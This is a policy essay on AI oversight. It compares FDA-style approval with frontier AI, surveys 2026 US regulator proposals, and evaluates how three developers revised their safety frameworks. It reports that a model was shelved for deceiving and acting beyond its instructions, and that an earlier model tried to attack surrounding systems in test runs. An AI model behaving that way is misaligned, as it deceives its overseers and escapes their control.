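A regulator can respond more strongly if it has the power to withhold approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test something and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. American drug law has worked this way since the reforms that followed the elixir and thalidomide disasters.

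The two powers reinforce each other. Because the FDA can refuse a drug, companies run more tests than they otherwise would and follow the FDA's methods. Companies also care about their reputation with the FDA, because new medicines earn more than old ones and the same officials will judge the next application. This incentive would probably also work on AI developers, which release new models often and earn much of their money from the latest ones.

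Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make drug approval workable. The table compares some of them with the state of frontier AI in 2026.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A particular molecule, registered before trials in people | A model that its developer may update several times a year and customers may connect to other software |
| A responsible company | A sponsor prepares the application and answers for it | One company trains the model, but others may modify it and build products on it |
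| Measurable harm | Researchers know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and how to count them | Researchers disagree about which harms to expect and how to measure them |
| Visible tests | Registration, hospitals and outside statisticians make trials hard to hide | Developers can run most tests in private |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine widely | A developer can use a powerful model internally without telling anyone |

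Measuring harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. Before a drug trial begins, researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome that will show whether the drug works, such as the share of patients alive after five years. So the company can't easily switch to a more flattering outcome after seeing the results. To measure how much a model helps with cyberattacks, an AI regulator could specify a similar endpoint, such as the share of simulated networks the model can break into. There is no agreed endpoint for the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

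Carpenter and Ezell also point out that some AI harms may be too unfamiliar for anyone to assign them a probability, and that harm may spread from one person or system to others, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in.

These differences are a good argument against copying the FDA but a weaker one against approval itself, because law helped create the conditions for drug approval. Trials are visible partly because companies have to register drugs before studying them in people. The FDA's standards also developed alongside pharmacology rather than after the science was finished. A legislature could require developers to register large training runs and could define which updates count as a new model, but it could not ensure that researchers find a reliable way to measure an unfamiliar danger. An approval system might therefore begin with cyberattacks, where tests are relatively good, and add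 other hazards as measurement improves.

Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent the incidents of July 2026, which happened during testing. American drug law requires companies to get permission before they begin trials in people. An AI law could likewise require developers to get permission before running a test in which a new model might reach outsiders. Developers run such tests constantly, so regulators would need to answer quickly, and might approve a company's test facility once instead of reviewing every test.

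### American proposals for an AI regulator

In 2026 politicians, companies and researchers in the United States proposed several forms of AI oversight. The proposals differ most in who would decide whether safety practices are good enough, and on what evidence.

| Proposal | Who would decide what is enough | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard levels and federal examiners | Government agencies | Examiners' tests and inspections inside the company |
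| Industry-funded standards body | The body, under government supervision if it follows its financial model | Tests of a model in the month before release |
| Senate duty of care | The commerce secretary, at least at first | The developer's proof that it took reasonable steps |
| White House agreement | Mostly the companies | Reports from auditors whom the companies hire |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November, gives the government the largest role. Federal agencies and national laboratories would sort models into hazard levels within six months and specify the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Biologists already use stricter laboratories for more dangerous organisms.

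The comparison with biology is imperfect because a biologist usually knows which organism will be studied before choosing the laboratory, while a developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing it. Better software around the model can also make it more capable later. The agencies would therefore have to assign a provisional level before training, based on forecasts, and raise it if tests showed that the forecast was too low.

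The same proposal would put teams of federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to buildings and models, to check safeguards during a model's development. They would not depend on the company for payment or permission. An examiner at OpenAI in May might have seen the agents' message board, but might also have missed its significance, as OpenAI's own staff did. Examiners would need the skill to recognise a warning and the authority to stop a test. The proposal describes their access in some detail but does not specify whether they could halt a model's training or release.

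Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of release in the United States once the process was shown to work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind.

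This could start sooner than a new federal agency, and the industry could pay salaries high enough to attract experts. A month of tests would find common failures but miss very rare ones, and the tests would come after the developer's riskiest internal work. The phrase "once the process has proved itself" also needs a definition; the spaceflight law never defined readiness.

Industry money raises a further problem. FINRA addresses it by having more public governors than industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public members' interests can shift over time. It recommends that only money from outside the industry fund the writing of standards that define "safe" and "tested", while companies could help pay for shared testing equipment. This is a good division because whoever writes the standard decides how much risk the public has to accept.

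Senators negotiating a bill in September preferred a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Developers could use a safety case as their proof, so this approach suits a field without settled rules. Its main weakness is that the secretary would decide what "reasonable" meant until courts had ruled on some cases, and a secretary who wanted fast releases might require very little.

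Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that it looks to the federal government to help test models. The government had agreed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Democrats were still asking to see it in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). There may be good reasons to keep some test details secret, but if the government also hides the level of risk it accepts, voters and legislators can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the standard was low.

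OpenAI supports binding rules in principle, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on its behalf for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. Yet Faisal reports that the company has resisted government-led oversight, saying the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and prefers to host outside organisations such as Apollo. OpenAI is probably right about the government's present capacity. Congress could require developers to admit accredited assessors while it pays to train federal ones. It could also set the assessors' access by law, so that they would not have to negotiate it with the company they were assessing.

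## Have AI developers' safety policies improved through use?

Congress has not given anyone else the job of judging whether AI models are safe enough, so American developers mostly decide for themselves, using frontier safety frameworks that they also write. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. All three have since revised their frameworks, which makes it possible to check for improvement.

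### Karnofsky's case for rough commitments

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made the case for expecting these policies to improve through use. He pointed out that nuclear regulators work with a limited list of ways to damage a reactor core, and that the FDA measures a drug's effects on outcomes chosen beforehand. AI developers have no comparable list or set of outcomes. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company would need to know which steps the model makes easier, for whom and by how much. The company may not be able to find this out until such a model exists, when it may already be dangerous.

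Karnofsky thought that mature risk management could take decades, as it had in other industries. He therefore doubted that either AI or regulation should be held back until then. He proposed instead that developers treat safety policies as they treat software, by releasing a rough version, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it.

He suggested that critics should complain less about missing rigour and more about slow progress. Critics could ask how often companies revised their policies, and whether the companies listed the important open questions and eventually resolved them. He conceded that companies had so far published few revisions.

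Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. These ties don't make his argument wrong, but a company could easily satisfy one of his measures, the frequency of revision, by revising its policy every month, even if it weakened the policy each time.

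### How the three policies changed

The table lists the main revisions. The last column is a judgement about what the developer had promised before and after.

| Revision | Main change | Reason the developer gave | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Rushed tests were worse tests | Looser |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify when models need stronger safeguards | Mostly clearer |
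| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Described as a minor revision | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Company's own plans separated from its advice to the industry; regular risk reports | One company cannot meet the highest standards alone | Looser on safeguards, stricter on reporting |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Manipulation no longer tracked; allowance for rivals' releases | A sharper focus on the most important risks | Mostly looser |
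| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Measures against models that deceive their developers | Experience with its models and advice from experts | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Manipulation added as a risk | To address the most serious threats | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Earlier warning levels and better security | To catch risks before they become critical | Stricter |

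Anthropic has revised its policy most often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version in less than three years. Anthropic keeps a public log that includes some of its failures. In October 2024 it listed four places where it had not met the letter of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed the tasks in another test without changing the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to leave the promised safety margin for a model scaled up sixfold.

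The company judged that none of these lapses had created much risk. It doubled the interval between tests and acknowledged in the new policy that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. Both changes may have been sensible, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. But when a company misses a deadline and then extends it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or given in.

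The change in February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place on its own. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

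In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress towards them. Outside experts must review the risk reports in certain circumstances, although Anthropic said its models at the time did not require this. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of Anthropic's board, the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewers.

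OpenAI replaced the December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with appropriate safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the two rules are more similar than this description suggests. OpenAI also removed manipulation from the framework and said it would address that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use.

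The new version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are worth having, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

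Google DeepMind has mostly added commitments, though it called its first policy exploratory. That policy covered autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research (Google DeepMind, 2024). A later version added harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), five months after OpenAI dropped it from its own policy. The next version introduced "tracked" capability levels, which require an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. That version also strengthened security against insiders, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic had narrowed its own protection against insiders a year earlier.

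Companies moved in opposite directions on manipulation and insiders, so they are probably not just learning the same lessons. They may face different risks, but none has published evidence that would show which of them was right.

The record is weaker on Karnofsky's other measure, resolving open questions. In 2023 Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher danger levels largely undefined and hoped to specify them once it knew more. By February 2026 they were still largely undefined, and the company restructured the policy instead. Anthropic also could not settle whether its models gave meaningful help with biological weapons. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies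 ended, which is too late for learning by iteration to work.

### Decisions that the policies altered

A company can revise its policy often without changing what it does. The clearest evidence that a policy has changed a company's actions comes from May 2025, when Anthropic activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3. These are meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that its new model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. To meet its own standard, it had developed increasingly accurate filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, and it says the policy gave it a reason to build them.

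Eight days before the activation, however, Anthropic had changed a footnote in its security standard. The earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore no longer required protection against, for example, a skilled employee acting alone. The earlier requirement may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic relaxed it only when the standard was about to apply.

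In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Although this conclusion meant that a report on the risk of sabotage was not formally required, Anthropic published one, as it had promised with the previous model. That was a reasonable way to handle an uncertain result, because readers could examine the reasoning.

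OpenAI faced a similar decision that August over its next model, Astra. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The company announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did, and it released the model two days later.

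For this level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) called for the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, stricter isolation of the company's test systems, and wider monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

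Astra's test results before release were encouraging. OpenAI built one test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, and other filters served as a backup.

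But OpenAI worked out much of what "adequate" meant after it knew how capable Astra was, while it had a product waiting to be released. It then judged the safeguards sufficient. That judgment may have been correct, but the framework contained no standard that outsiders could check it against.

It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the framework caused. OpenAI paused training partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, which the framework had not prevented. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered most dangerous, which left some tests unmonitored. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model involved. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules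 post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company told reporters that its new measures were part of a wider tightening as models become more capable, and not simply a reaction to the break-in.

### What GPT-6.1 Astra failed

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Unauthorised actions are especially worrying in a model meant to work that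 way.

This is strong evidence that an internal safety standard can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the published framework can. The framework's 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but has no separate category and threshold for deception. The internal standard probably came from the stricter requirements for aligned behaviour that OpenAI had introduced that summer. OpenAI has not said how often the model deceived people, how often it was allowed to, or whether anyone set that limit before seeing the results.

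OpenAI also gave up less with this decision than it would have by shelving the first Astra, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month. A harder test would be a model that fails when the company has nothing else to sell and a rival has just released something better.

Two days later Google announced that, for now, only a limited group would have access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both the critical levels and the new tracked levels. So Google is using the levels it added in April, although this does not prove that they were the reason for restricting access.

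### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and preparation for existential risks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The table shows the institute's overall grades and SaferAI's percentages.

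| Developer | Institute, December 2024 | Institute, July 2025 | Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | 20% |

The institute's grades rose over the year, which fits Karnofsky's prediction, but SaferAI's scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell between October 2024 and July 2025. The trends are hard to compare because raters revise their criteria, though both raters found every company well short of a good score. Both rely heavily on what companies publish, so a developer can raise its grade by explaining its safeguards better, and one with good safeguards but poor documents may score badly.

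GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* assesses the 2026 rewrite but doesn't score it. GovAI valued the risk reports and roadmap, but noted that they still depend largely on Anthropic's own account. On balance, it thought an honest policy was better than commitments the company would not keep. It worried most that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

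The number of policies has grown. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Anthropic had hoped other developers would imitate its policy. But companies that copy each other's policies can also copy a weaker version.

### Learning, or bending to competition

Developers say their revisions reflect experience. A critic can reply that companies relax whatever would slow them down and call it learning. Each explanation fits part of the record. Developers have strengthened safeguards that were not too burdensome to build, such as filters and monitoring. The promises they have loosened were often ones that might have forced them to stop while competitors continued. Google DeepMind's additions are the main exception to the critic's account, but the company has not yet publicly had to abandon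 a model because of them.

OpenAI's pause is more evidence against a purely competitive explanation. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, yet OpenAI accepted a delay that its closest rival did not. However, OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the break-in.

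Competition can lower standards even if every company reasons honestly. Suppose there are ten serious break-ins a year before any company releases a model that is good at hacking. The first release raises the number to 20, and a second company's similar model raises it to 21. The second company can truthfully say that it added only one. If the first company expected the second to release its model anyway, it can also say that it added only one, and neither takes responsibility for the other nine of the 11 extra break-ins. A policy that lets a developer adjust its safeguards to match a rival's encourages this reasoning. OpenAI's condition about overall risk does not remove the problem, because each adjustment may look small.

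More revisions alone will not show which explanation is right, but developers could publish evidence that would. Before training a model, they could set a threshold and its safeguards and file both with an outside body. The model would have to meet the version in force when training began, even if the company changed the policy later. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could have seen whether the model exceeded a fixed limit on deception or executives decided afterwards that the results looked bad.

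When a company moves a threshold, it could report whether its current models would pass under both the old and the new one. If a model passes only under the new one, the company would have to explain why the old threshold was wrong. A change that responds to a documented fault well before a model nears the limit looks more like learning than one made a week before the limit applies. By that measure, the 2024 change to the interval between tests looks better than the footnote on insiders. The 2026 rewrite is harder to classify, because Anthropic gave its reasons openly but also said it wanted to make the change before reaching the higher levels.

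### Whether to leave the judgement to developers

Anthropic has replied to its critics that it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Karnofsky has since argued that rigid promises can force a company to spend effort on measures that no longer help, and that little is gained if the careful companies stop while the others carry on. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

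These are serious points. A rule written in 2023, when language models were mostly used for chat, could easily have been wrong for agents that run code for days. Developers also know their systems better than anyone else, and Karnofsky recognised that legislatures revise their rules far more slowly than companies do.

But these arguments support flexible rules more than letting developers judge themselves. The same company usually chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets an ambiguous result and can then rewrite the threshold. OpenAI has an internal advisory group, but the company's leaders may reject its advice. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). People outside the company have few ways to find out how much authority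 the team has.

California and the EU now require developers to publish frameworks, and OpenAI has called for safety cases as well, but with either step alone, the company still makes the final decision. An outside body could control the thresholds and approve changes to them, while developers choose their own safeguards. It could act within weeks, which would preserve most of the flexibility Karnofsky wanted.

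Anthropic's policy contains the strongest argument for such a body. The company now publishes one list of safeguards that it plans to adopt and a more ambitious list that it believes would adequately manage the risks if the whole industry adopted it. It also promises to report any gap between its current measures and the second list. If there is a gap, Anthropic may have the best practices of any developer and still fall short of what it considers enough.
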